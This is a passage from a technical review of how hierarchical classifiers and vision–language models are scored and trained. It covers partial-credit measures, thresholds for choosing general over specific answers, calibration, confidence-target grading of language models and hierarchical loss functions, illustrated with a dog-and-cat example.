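Lenient measures can favour vague answers. Kosmopoulos and colleagues describe an existing measure that counts only the first label at which the answer's path and the reference answer's path diverge. On the dog-and-cat tree, "retriever", "dog" and "animal" each have a penalty of 1, because each leaves one label missing. Every false answer has a penalty of 2, because it has one missing label and one wrong one. Kosmopoulos and colleagues observe that this favours systems that stop early in the hierarchy.

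### How the shape of the hierarchy changes the score

Golden retrievers and beagles are both dog breeds, but the example tree puts golden retrievers in a retriever group and beagles directly under "dog". "Dog" is therefore two links from "golden retriever" and one from "beagle", with Wu–Palmer scores of 0.67 and 0.80. The extra level changes how much credit the same answer earns. Jiang–Conrath distance based on leaf counts avoids this, since "dog" is 1.58 bits from either breed.

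Depth also affects how much credit wrong answers get. Kiritchenko and colleagues object that path length is 2 for any pair of siblings, whether they are near the root or ten levels down, although confusing two broad categories is usually worse. Precision, recall and Wu–Palmer correct for this, but in a deep hierarchy they can give wrong answers very high scores. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues describe a picture of Stirling Castle labelled "Château de Ranrouët", a castle in France. The answer scores 0.83 on both precision and recall, because the two castles share five of the six labels on their paths.

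Kosmopoulos and colleagues object to counting every ancestor for a different reason, that it over-penalizes errors at labels with many ancestors. Their alternative counts labels only up to the lowest common ancestor. For single answers in a tree, its F-score is 2 / (path length + 2), so it ranks answers exactly as path length does, and "dog" again ties with "Labrador".

A threshold is another way to limit credit for wrong answers. *Tutorial on Answering Questions about Images with Deep Learning* (2016) grades answers with Wu–Palmer but adds a threshold because the plain scores worked poorly for indoor objects, many of which are at similar levels of WordNet. A threshold can also remove credit from true answers. In the example tree, a threshold of 0.80 would exclude both the wrong answer "Labrador" and the true answer "dog".

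Densely divided branches are a problem for both approaches. Jiang and Conrath note that some plant labels in WordNet have several hundred children. Two of those children are probably much more alike than two children of a label with only a few, but the path length between them is still 2. Information content calculated from leaf counts responds to density, but sometimes too strongly. If a hierarchy listed 98 breeds of dog and two of cat, "dog" would carry only 0.03 bits and "cat" 5.64. Lin's measure would then give "dog" 0.01 for a golden retriever, down from 0.48, even though the answer means the same thing.

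Calculating information content from how often words occur in text avoids relying on leaf counts, but the results then depend on the text. Resnik used a collection of one million words and counted each noun towards every category that contained it. The counts did not separate a word's meanings, so "tobacco" came out as more similar to "horse", which is also slang for heroin, than to "alcohol". Jiang and Conrath used a smaller collection in which people had marked the meaning of each word, but it contained only about a quarter of WordNet's noun meanings, so they had to estimate frequencies for the rest.

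Some labels also have more than one parent, so two labels may have several routes between them and several lowest common ancestors. Path length normally uses the shortest route, and Resnik's measure uses the common ancestor with the most information content. Lin's formula for hierarchies assumes a tree. Precision and recall still work if the sets include every ancestor, but an extra parent changes the scores. If "golden retriever" were also a child of "long-haired dog", its set would grow from four labels to five, and the recall of "retriever" would fall from 0.75 to 0.60.

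Snæbjarnarson and colleagues built a tree from Wikidata, a large public database of facts. When a label had several routes to the root, they kept the longest. This gives every label a single path, but a longer path also lowers the recall of general answers near the root.

### Scoring answers in free text

All these measures require two labels from the hierarchy, but a vision–language model, which takes pictures and text as input, replies in ordinary words. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues first checked whether common text-similarity measures could estimate the distance between labels without a hierarchy. They drew 100,000 pairs of labels from two hierarchies, one of 10,000 species and one from Wikidata that includes food, vehicles, sports and landmarks. One label in each pair was a leaf, and the other was up to seven links away.

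They then compared each text measure with hierarchical precision and recall using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 if two measures put everything in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For recall, they used only pairs in which the second label was an ancestor of the first. This kept precision at 1, so the test isolated how specific the answer was.

| Text measure | Precision, species | Recall, species | Precision, Wikidata | Recall, Wikidata |
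|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Answer contains the label | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE (shared words) | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| METEOR (shared words, stems and synonyms) | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore (meaning, word by word) | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| SentenceBERT (meaning of the whole text) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Implication model | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.17 | 0.19 |
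| CLIP, text with text | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| CLIP, picture with text | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The best results came from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, when it compared the second label with a photograph of the first, but no correlation exceeded 0.49. Shared words helped somewhat, probably because many specific names contain the general one, as "gray seal" contains "seal".

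The implication model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, did badly in both tests. Its low correlations with recall partly result from the design. "Dog" and "animal" both follow from "golden retriever", so even a perfect implication model would not rank one above the other. Its precision results are more worrying, because there it should have separated true ancestors from false labels.

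Snæbjarnarson and colleagues therefore matched each reply to a label in the hierarchy before scoring it. Their method looks for a label that appears word for word in the reply, starting with the ten that CLIP rates as most similar. If it finds none, it looks for shared sequences of four, three or two words. If that also fails and the best candidates have nearly equal CLIP scores, it chooses the most specific ancestor that enough of them share. Otherwise, it takes the candidate with the highest score.

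On 416 replies matched to labels by hand, the best version of the method chose the same label as the human in 47.1% of cases, compared with 17.5% for exact matching. Its hierarchical F-score was 0.80, so many of its mistakes were close to the right label.

Even close mistakes in matching matter when measuring how specific a model is. In one published example, LLaVA, an open vision–language model, correctly answered "Dragonfly" for a gray petaltail. The method matched this to "skimmers", a different family of dragonflies, which turned a true general answer into a false specific one. It matched "Plant" to "dicots" for a nettle, which gave the model credit for detail it had not supplied. The method also discarded detail that a model had supplied, as when it matched "Strawberry poison frog" to "animals".

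Snæbjarnarson and colleagues then tested eight models on 6,000 pictures from each collection. The rankings changed with the measure. For species, LLaVA came last in exact match, with 0.4%, but second in hierarchical precision. GPT-4 came first in exact match and recall but not in precision, so they concluded that it gave more specific answers but made more mistakes.

The published scores don't support that conclusion well. GPT-4 has an average precision of 0.34 and an average recall of 0.69 on species. Precision can be lower than recall only if the answer is deeper in the hierarchy than the reference answer, which is impossible here because every reference answer is a species, the lowest level. On the Wikidata collection, GPT-4 matched the reference answer exactly 79% of the time, yet its average precision is 0.17. An exact match should score 1 for both precision and recall, so both averages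 should be at least 0.79, and swapped columns would not explain the 0.17.

The same doubt applies to the comparison of prompts. The first prompt contained only the question and the format for the answer. The second included instructions to be as specific as possible, to guess if unsure and not to mention uncertainty. Two of the eight models had not been trained to follow instructions and got the same prompt both times, and LLaVA's answers barely changed. On species, the other models gained on either precision or recall and lost on the other, except GPT-4, which improved on both with the second prompt. On the Wikidata collection, about half of the models improved on both. Since the second prompt called for both guesses and detail, the experiment can't separate their effects.

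Snæbjarnarson and colleagues asked for caution only in a small additional experiment with birds. They had ChatGPT rewrite the prompt for Llama 3.2 Vision over 30 rounds, using precision and recall on 20 pictures as feedback, and tested the results on 200 more. They told ChatGPT that always answering "bird" would give perfect precision and a recall of 0.5, and asked it to keep precision as close to 1 as possible and then raise recall above 0.5.

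## The confidence below which a general answer scores better

Any scoring rule that gives partial credit also determines when a general answer is the better choice. The closer the credit for "dog" is to the credit for "golden retriever", the more confident a model must be in the breed for naming it to score better on average. The retreat threshold is the confidence at which both answers have the same expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

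### Deriving the retreat threshold

Suppose a model has to choose between a specific answer, such as "golden retriever", and its parent, "retriever". Let p be the probability that the specific answer is right, and P the node probability of the parent. The specific answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and s if the truth is a sibling, such as "Labrador". The parent earns c if it is true. If the truth lies outside the parent, both answers earn the same.

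Leaving out that last case, the specific answer has an expected score of p + s(P − p), and the parent has an expected score of cP. The parent therefore scores better when cP > p + s(P − p), which rearranges to:

p/P < (c − s)/(1 − s)

The left side is the probability that the specific answer is true if its parent is true. In the tree of dogs and cats, the parent of "golden retriever" is "retriever", and the model's probability that a retriever is a golden retriever is 0.38/0.65, or 58%. The right side is the retreat threshold, which depends only on the scoring.

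| Credit for a true parent (c) | Score for a wrong sibling (s) | Retreat threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

When a wrong sibling earns nothing, the threshold equals c, the credit for the general answer. If a grader gives 0.9 for "retriever", for example, that answer scores better unless the model is more than 90% sure which retriever it is.

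When c equals s, a guess scores at least as high as the parent, however unsure the model is, and scores higher if it is right. Resnik's similarity measure and hierarchical recall both work this way.

Credit for near misses therefore offsets credit for general answers. A designer might raise c to 0.9 so that cautious answers get a fair score, but if a near miss such as "Labrador" earns 0.8, the threshold is no higher than with c at 0.5 and no credit for near misses. A penalty for wrong answers raises the threshold.

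### Why the same credit at every level favours the root

The formula also works for more distant ancestors. Suppose a grader gives 0.5 for any true ancestor and nothing for a wrong answer. "Golden retriever" then scores better than "retriever", because the ratio of their node probabilities is 0.58, which is above the threshold of 0.50. But "animal" scores better than "golden retriever", because "animal" has a node probability of 1.00 and the ratio is only 0.38. The expected scores are 0.50 for "animal", 0.40 for "dog", 0.33 for "retriever" and 0.38 for "golden retriever".

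If every ancestor earns the same credit, the root is always the best of them, because it is the most likely to be true. So "retriever" and "dog" can never be the best answer under this grader. If the model's confidence in the breed fell from 0.51 to 0.49, its best answer would change from "golden retriever" to "animal". A label in the middle of the tree can be the best answer only if credit falls as labels become more general.

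### The one-half rule for path length

Path length does account for how general a label is, because it counts the links between the answer and the truth. *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Hierarchical Classification* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) proved that the deepest label with a node probability above one half has the lowest expected path length. In the example, that label is "retriever", at 0.65.

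To prove this, suppose an answer moves down one link, from a label to a child whose node probability is q. If the truth is at or below the child, the answer gets one link closer to it; otherwise, it gets one link further away. The expected change in distance is therefore (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q, so the move reduces the expected distance only if q is above one half.

The expected distance for any label is the root's expected distance plus the change for each link on the way down. The root, "animal", has an expected distance of 2.65 links. Moving to "dog" changes this by 1 − 2 × 0.80 = −0.60, to 2.05, and moving to "retriever" subtracts another 0.30, leaving 1.75. The last step, to "golden retriever", adds 0.24, for a distance of 1.99.

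Siblings don't overlap, so at most one child of any label can have a probability above one half, and a child can't be more probable than its parent. The links that reduce the expected distance therefore form a single unbroken path down from the root. The best answer is at the end of that path, because going further down or onto another branch never reduces the distance.

The links don't need to be equally long. A longer link increases the possible gain and the possible loss by the same factor, so they still balance at a confidence of one half. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this surprising. It applies to Jiang–Conrath distance, from the previous section, which is a path length in which each link is as long as the information it adds. The best answer under that measure is therefore also "retriever". Disagreements about link lengths affect the penalty for a mistake, but not which answer is best.

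The one-half rule uses p, whereas the earlier formula uses p/P. The earlier formula doesn't fit path length, because it assumes that the two answers score the same when the truth lies outside the parent. If the animal is a beagle, "golden retriever" is three links away and "retriever" only two. Applied anyway, the formula would favour "golden retriever". A match, a true parent and a wrong sibling are 0, 1 and 2 links away, which corresponds to c = 0.5 and s = 0, and p/P is 0.58, which is above the resulting threshold of 0.50.

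To include this case, let e be how much more the specific answer loses when the parent is false. The general answer then scores better if (c − s)(P − p) + e(1 − P) is greater than (1 − c)p. For path length, e is 0.5 on the same scale, and the condition simplifies to p < 1/2.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried the rule on real data, including a directory of web pages with about 17,000 labels. They estimated the probability of each label and chose the deepest label with a probability above one half. The average distance from the correct label was 3.16 links in the hierarchy, compared with 3.96 for a standard classifier that ignored the hierarchy and 4.65 for always answering with the root. They trained the two classifiers differently, so the rule may not account for the whole improvement.

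### Requiring more than one half

A label that just passes the one-half rule is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Cao, Feng and An (2024), in *Consistent Hierarchical Classification with A Generalized Metric*, consider this too weak for tasks where mistakes are costly. They add a penalty to the path length for every level that the answer lies below the root. If the penalty is c per level, the best answer is the deepest label with a node probability above (1 + c)/2. (This c is a penalty on depth and has nothing to do with the credit c in the earlier formula.)

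The reasoning is the same as before, except that each step down now adds a penalty c, so the expected change is 1 + c − 2q. With a penalty of 0.4, the threshold is 0.70 and the best answer in the example becomes "dog". With a penalty of 0.8, the threshold is 0.90, and only "animal" passes it.

Penalizing wrong detail more than missing detail also raises the threshold. In *Bayes-optimal Hierarchical Classification over Asymmetric Tree-Distance Loss*, an undergraduate project report, Mekala and Gupta (2018) calculate the threshold for each link by dividing the penalty for a wrong step down by the sum of that penalty and the penalty for a missing step. If the penalty for wrong detail is three times the penalty for missing detail, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Cao and colleagues' penalty gives the same threshold when it is 0.5.

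Mekala and Gupta's rule holds only if the threshold is at least one half at the top of the tree and never falls on the way down. If the threshold fell, a label could fail its own threshold while one of its children passed a lower one. A program that stopped at the first failure would then miss the child, which might be a better answer.

*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) uses a medical example to show how a model can meet a high confidence threshold with a more general answer. A model classifying a brain scan assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three types of malignant tumour. If it could only name a type or decline to answer, it would have to decline at any threshold above 0.33. But the three probabilities add up to 0.99, so at any threshold up to 0.99 it can still report that the tumour is malignant.

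### One picture, four best answers

The table below gives the expected scores of four labels for the same photograph, using the same probabilities throughout. Lower is better for the two path-length scores, and higher is better for the rest.

| Score | Animal | Dog | Retriever | Golden retriever | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | Golden retriever |
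| Full credit for any true label | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.38 | Animal |
| Half credit for any true ancestor | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.38 | Animal |
| Path length | 2.65 | 2.05 | 1.75 | 1.99 | Retriever |
| Path length plus 0.4 per level | 2.65 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 3.19 | Dog |
| Expected information (bits) | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.88 | Golden retriever |
| Hierarchical F-score, β = 1 | 0.435 | 0.633 | 0.724 | 0.725 | Golden retriever |
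| Hierarchical F-score, β = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.71 | Retriever |

Each of the four labels is the best answer under at least one of these scores.

Expected information is a label's information content multiplied by its node probability, so a wrong answer scores nothing. "Retriever" carries 57% as much information as "golden retriever", so the general answer scores better only when "golden retriever" is less than 0.57 times as probable as "retriever". The model's ratio is 0.58, so "golden retriever" is narrowly the best answer under this score, even though the model considers it more likely to be wrong than right.

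With β = 1, the F-score ranks "golden retriever" only slightly above "retriever". Moving one percentage point of probability from golden retriever to Labrador would make "retriever" the best answer. With β = 0.5, "retriever" and "dog" both score better than "golden retriever".

### How much the right rule gains in practice

Many classifiers give their most likely leaf, however the answer will be scored. Plaud and colleagues tested how much a classifier gains by choosing the answer with the best expected score instead. They worked out how to find this answer for any measure that meets their two conditions for being "hierarchically reasonable".

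Each label has two thresholds, calculated from the measure. If the label's node probability is above the upper threshold, the label's parent can't be the best answer. If it is below the lower threshold, the label itself can't be the best answer. When the measure is path length, both thresholds are one half, which gives the one-half rule again.

Other measures leave a gap between the thresholds. For "golden retriever" in the example, the Wu–Palmer thresholds are 0.25 and 0.43. The model's confidence of 0.38 falls between them, so a program has to compare the expected scores. It compares only a few labels, because the thresholds have already ruled out most of the tree. On the tested hierarchies, the method was about 60 times faster than checking every label.

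The hierarchical F-score needed a separate method because Plaud and colleagues allowed answers that combine several labels, such as "retriever or cat". The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the size of the tree, so checking them all is impractical. In the dog-and-cat example, "golden retriever" still has the highest expected score at β = 1, even when combinations are allowed.

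Plaud and colleagues tested the rules on image classifiers with two hierarchies, one covering 608 everyday categories and the other 1,010 species. The best rule for each score typically improved the result by 1% to 5% over the average of the other rules, and by about 10% for path length. Its lead over the best alternative was smaller. They explain that the gains were modest because classifiers are nearly certain about many pictures, and any sensible rule then gives the same answer.

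The experiment used blurred pictures to test what happens when a model is less certain. In one example, VGG11, an older classifier, labeled a picture of a golden retriever at four levels of blur. When it always gave its most likely leaf, it was wrong at the two highest levels. With the best rule for the F-score, it switched from "golden retriever" to "hunting dog", which was still correct. With the one-half rule, it answered "carnivore" for the most blurred picture. Across all the models and both hierarchies, the disadvantage of the simpler rules grew as the blur increased.

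The shift to more general answers in this experiment is clearly justified, because the classifier and the scoring rule stayed the same and only the information in the pictures changed.

### When only the exact answer counts

Most tests of language models give 1 for the expected answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this teaches models to bluff. If "I don't know" always scores zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

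"Why Language Models Hallucinate" notes that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" in place of "Sometime in autumn". Suppose a model knows only that someone's birthday is in September, October or November, and considers all 91 days equally likely. Any date it names has a 1.1% chance of being right, so under exact matching a guess has an expected score of 0.011, while "sometime in autumn" scores zero. Because the general answer is certain to be correct, it would score better than a guess if it earned any credit above 0.011.

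This argument depends on the grader rejecting the general answer. If the grader's matching rule accepts "sometime in autumn", right-or-wrong scoring favours vague answers instead.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer and a score of 0 for "I don't know". Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9.

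Answering "I don't know" is a special case of the retreat formula. Like the root of a hierarchy, it carries no information and is never wrong, so P is 1. With c = 0 and a penalty of L for mistakes, the threshold is L/(1 + L). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent version without penalties, in which "I don't know" earns t and a wrong answer earns 0.

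Plain accuracy can be misleading. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the company's GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer mistakes because it often declined to answer.

In another test, a model answered each question twice and declined to answer if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced accuracy from 71% to 61%, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers from 28% to 9%. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

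Neither version specifies how to score a true but general answer. If the grader treats "sometime in autumn" as a failure to answer, as SimpleQA's usually does, that answer scores the same as "I don't know", and the model gains nothing by sharing what it knows. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete. It describes a better aim, that the model give the most useful response in which it has at least confidence t. In a hierarchy, that would usually be the most specific label that meets the threshold.

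### When the model's confidence is wrong

All these rules depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. If a model is well calibrated, then 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.70, for example, are right. An overconfident model passes the threshold too easily and gives too much detail, while an underconfident one gives general answers too often and looks vague even though it follows the rule exactly.

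Changing a model's confidence can change which answer the one-half rule chooses, even if the model still ranks the breeds in the same order. Temperature scaling, a common way to adjust confidence, divides a classifier's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of golden retriever from 0.38 to 0.55, so the rule would choose the breed. A temperature of 3 would lower the probability of retriever from 0.65 to 0.48, so the rule would choose "dog". If the original probabilities were accurate, the first mistake would add 0.24 links to the expected distance and the second would add 0.30.

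Goren and colleagues recommend adjusting the leaf probabilities in this way before adding them up, because small errors can accumulate. If a label has 100 leaves and each leaf's probability is 0.001 too high, the label's probability is 0.10 too high. But some errors cancel out. If a model gives golden retriever 0.20 too much and Labrador 0.20 too little, the probability for "retriever" is still right. Adding up probabilities therefore helps when a model confuses siblings, but not when it overestimates a whole branch.

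Some of Plaud and colleagues' results look like underconfidence. A classifier called ConvNeXt Tiny was an average of 0.83 links from the truth with the one-half rule, but 0.81 when it always gave its most likely leaf. If its probabilities were accurate, the rule could do worse only by chance. Many of the specific labels the rule rejected were probably right more than half the time, even though the classifier gave them probabilities below one half. The rule worked much better for AlexNet, an older and less accurate classifier, cutting its average distance from 2.54 links to 2.12.

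Language models show the opposite problem. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA and stated the scoring rule in each question. The models declined more often as the confidence threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.90 (penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer), all four would have scored better by declining every question.

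Overconfidence lowers the score more when the threshold t is high. If an answer's true chance of being right is q, its expected score under these penalties is (q − t)/(1 − t). An answer whose chance of being right is 0.10 below the threshold loses 0.2 points on average when t is 0.5, but a full point when t is 0.9. A strict penalty meant to encourage careful answers can therefore give a very low score to a model that knows a lot but misjudges how likely its answers are to be right.

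One remedy is to choose the threshold by experiment. Goren and colleagues start from the most likely leaf and move up the tree until the node probability reaches the threshold. They set the threshold using separate labelled pictures, so that the answers meet a target accuracy with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a threshold of 0.77 reduced one classifier's error rate from 13% to 4%. On average, its answers were still 80% as informative as naming a leaf every time.

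## Classifiers trained with hierarchical losses

The decision rules in the previous section change only how the classifier's probabilities become an answer. A hierarchy can also be built into the training loss, a number that measures how bad the classifier's output is for one training example. Training adjusts the classifier in small steps to reduce this loss.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct leaf. In the dog-and-cat example, "golden retriever" has a probability of 0.38, so the loss is −ln 0.38 = 0.97. The loss would be the same if the other 0.62 were all on "Labrador" or all on "Persian", so cross-entropy does not penalize confusion with a cat more than confusion with another breed of dog.

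### How the tree enters the loss

The simplest change is to use node probabilities. For a training picture labelled only "dog", the loss becomes −ln 0.80 = 0.22, and probability on any breed of dog lowers the loss. But Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026) point out in *When Labels Have Structure* that this has no effect if every training label is a leaf, because a leaf has nothing below it to add up and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy again.

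Weighting the levels of the tree solves this problem. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, split the probability of a leaf into one factor for each step down from the root. For the golden retriever these are 0.80 for "dog", 0.65/0.80 = 0.81 for "retriever" if it is a dog, and 0.38/0.65 = 0.58 for "golden retriever" if it is a retriever. Their hierarchical cross-entropy is

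L = −Σ λ × ln p(label | parent),

where the sum runs over the steps on the correct path and the weight λ shrinks by a constant factor at each level. If all the weights are 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. If they are 1, ½ and ¼, it is 0.22 + ½ × 0.21 + ¼ × 0.54 = 0.46.

This affects training through the gradient, which determines which way and how strongly a small training step pushes each leaf's raw score.

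| Leaf | Push from ordinary cross-entropy | Push from hierarchical cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever (correct) | +0.62 | +0.25 |
| Labrador | −0.27 | 0.00 |
| Beagle | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Persian | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Siamese | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Both losses lower the scores of the two cats equally. The hierarchical loss barely changes the Labrador's score and raises the golden retriever's less than the other loss does, so it places relatively more weight on separating dogs from cats than on separating breeds.

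The loss does not reward a model for understating its confidence, though. Each step down the tree has its own cross-entropy, which is lowest on average when the probabilities are accurate, and weighting the steps doesn't change that.

Soft labels, the other method that Bertinetto and colleagues proposed, do change which probabilities minimize the loss. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 on the correct leaf. Soft labels divide the target among all the leaves in proportion to exp(−β × d), where d is the height of a leaf's lowest common ancestor with the correct leaf, divided by the height of the tree. With β = 5, the target for the photograph is 81% golden retriever, 15% Labrador, 3% beagle and about 0.5% for each cat. A classifier that is certain of the breed therefore gets a lower loss by reporting 81% than 100%.

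### An early loss that was hard to optimise

Wu, Tygert and LeCun had already tried a different formula in *Hierarchical loss for classification* (2017). They score an output by its "win", a weighted average of the node probabilities on the correct path. The weights halve at each level below the root, and the leaf's weight is doubled so that the weights add up to 1. For the golden retriever, the win is ½ × 0.80 + ¼ × 0.65 + ¼ × 0.38 = 0.66. They trained text classifiers to maximise either the win or its logarithm.

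The table shows how often each classifier chose the right broad group and how often it chose the exact leaf. The classifiers always had to name a leaf, so the broad group is the one that contains the leaf they named.

| Texts | Leaves | Ordinary cross-entropy (broad / exact) | Win (broad / exact) | Logarithm of win (broad / exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news by industry | 254 | 88% / 80% | 74% / 21% | 87% / 53% |
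| The same, one training text per leaf | 254 | 20.9% / 5.1% | 23.5% / 5.2% | 25.8% / 6.4% |
| Yahoo Answers by topic | 10 | 80% / 72% | 79% / 50% | 80% / 71% |
| DBpedia articles by category | 14 | 99.2% / 98.6% | 98.9% / 63.6% | 99.2% / 98.5% |
| Wikipedia articles on fish | 1,298 | 38% / 6.5% | 28% / 0.0% | 60% / 1.4% |
| Other Wikipedia extracts | 288 | 61% / 23% | 46% / 1% | 66% / 1% |

The direct version did badly almost everywhere. On the fish articles it assigned the same leaf to every text. Taking the logarithm helped, but it clearly improved both kinds of accuracy only on the Reuters texts with one training example per leaf. On the fish articles it raised broad accuracy from 38% to 60%, matching a classifier trained on the broad groups alone, but exact accuracy fell from 6.5% to 1.4%.

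Wu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation got stuck. They used plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, from a random starting point. In their view, leaves in the same group should share what they learn, but this method adjusts each leaf's parameters independently. They concluded that, for now, their formula was more useful for measuring a finished classifier than for training one.

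The formula suggests a further reason. Suppose a classifier is certain that a picture shows a retriever but gives the correct breed a probability of only 0.01. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the correct leaf's score up by 0.99, and the hierarchical cross-entropy above pushes it up by 0.25. The logarithm of the win pushes it up by only 0.003, because the classifier already has three quarters of the maximum win. Training on the logarithm of the win therefore does very little to teach a classifier to tell the members of a group apart once it has found the right group.

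With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, Bertinetto and colleagues' loss gives the three node probabilities weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, the same as Wu and colleagues' loss. But it averages the logarithms of the probabilities, whereas Wu and colleagues take the logarithm of the average. Averaging the logarithms makes the loss very large if any one probability is close to zero, so the classifier has to give the correct leaf some probability too.

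### Milder mistakes, and more of them

Bertinetto and colleagues began by observing that ImageNet classifiers had come to make far fewer mistakes over several years, but that the remaining mistakes were about as severe as before. They measured severity by the height, in the class hierarchy, of the lowest common ancestor of the wrong answer and the correct one.

They then trained ResNet-18 with different losses on 608 everyday categories and on 1,010 species. These are the results for the everyday categories. A larger α or a smaller β gives the hierarchy more influence.

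| Loss | Wrong answers | Average severity of a mistake | Average distance over all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.2 | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 31.7% | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

The stronger settings made the average mistake about 5% less severe, but added more than five mistakes per hundred pictures. The last column counts correct answers as zero, and by that measure the answers ended up further from the truth. On the species, a weak setting lowered severity slightly, from 2.43 to 2.33, while the error rate stayed at 44.0%. Soft labels with β = 10 lowered severity to 2.10 but raised the error rate to 55.5%.

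Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, repeated the comparison and counted the classifiers' mistakes at each severity. The number of severe mistakes hardly changed. Average severity had fallen mainly because the classifiers made additional mild mistakes. If a classifier makes ten mistakes of severity 3 and then adds ten of severity 1, its average severity drops from 3 to 2, although the original mistakes are no milder.

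They also found that the hierarchical losses made the classifiers' probabilities less reliable, though their results support this much better for soft labels than for hierarchical cross-entropy. On the everyday categories, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.6% for ordinary cross-entropy, 4.0% for hierarchical cross-entropy with α = 0.5, and 59% for soft labels with β = 5. On the species, two of the four settings of hierarchical cross-entropy had a smaller gap than ordinary cross-entropy.

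The formula for soft labels explains the 59%. With 608 leaves and β = 5, the wrong leaves together get at least four times the share of the correct one, even if they are all as far from it as the tree allows. The target for the correct leaf is therefore below 20%, and a classifier that learns this target perfectly will never assign more than 20% confidence to any leaf, however clear the picture.

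Karthik and colleagues recommend training with ordinary cross-entropy and then choosing the leaf with the lowest expected severity. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for Persian, 0.35 for golden retriever and 0.25 for Labrador. "Persian" is the most likely leaf, but its expected severity is 0.60 × 3 = 1.80. The expected severity of "golden retriever" is 0.25 × 1 + 0.40 × 3 = 1.45, so the rule selects "golden retriever". They proved that the rule never changes the answer if one leaf has a probability above one half. It therefore barely reduced accuracy, but it also reduced the severity of first answers only slightly. It improved the ranking of the alternatives more.

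### Training labels at mixed levels of detail

Hierarchical losses have a clearer use when training labels differ in detail. Biologists can label a single cell's type by measuring which genes are active in it. One study may label a cell "T cell" where another would use a specific kind of T cell. Ordinary cross-entropy treats the two labels as mutually exclusive, so it penalizes a classifier for giving the more specific answer when the label is the general one.

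*Improving atlas-scale single-cell annotation models with hierarchical cross-entropy loss* (Cultrera di Montesano, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) uses the simple loss described first, the negative logarithm of the label's node probability, so probability on any subtype of T cell counts towards "T cell". *Sfaira accelerates data and model reuse in single cell genomics* had earlier proposed a similar loss, "aggregated cross-entropy", for pooling cells from studies that labelled them at different levels.

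The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on 15.2 million human cells labeled with 164 cell types. The classifiers' average F-scores were 80% to 84% on cells from new donors, but only 52% to 57% on 2.6 million cells from 21 studies published later. The hierarchical loss raised the scores on the later studies by 12 to 15 points, recovering about half of the drop, even though the researchers kept the settings that suited ordinary cross-entropy.

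The largest gains were for general cell types whose relatives also appeared in the training data, where the loss can add across related types. Because the grader accepts a subtype of the reference label but not a more general type, some of the gain may come from more specific answers that nobody checked. Neither this loss nor this grader favors vague answers.

In *BMFM-RNA*, Danziger, Dandala and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model of gene activity with a similar loss. On a collection of immune cells, the model often predicted either the reference label or a more specific one. For central memory CD4-positive T cells, the correct leaf had an average probability of only 0.398, with much of the rest on nearby leaves. Summing the leaf probabilities gave a high probability for "CD4-positive" but a much lower one for "memory".

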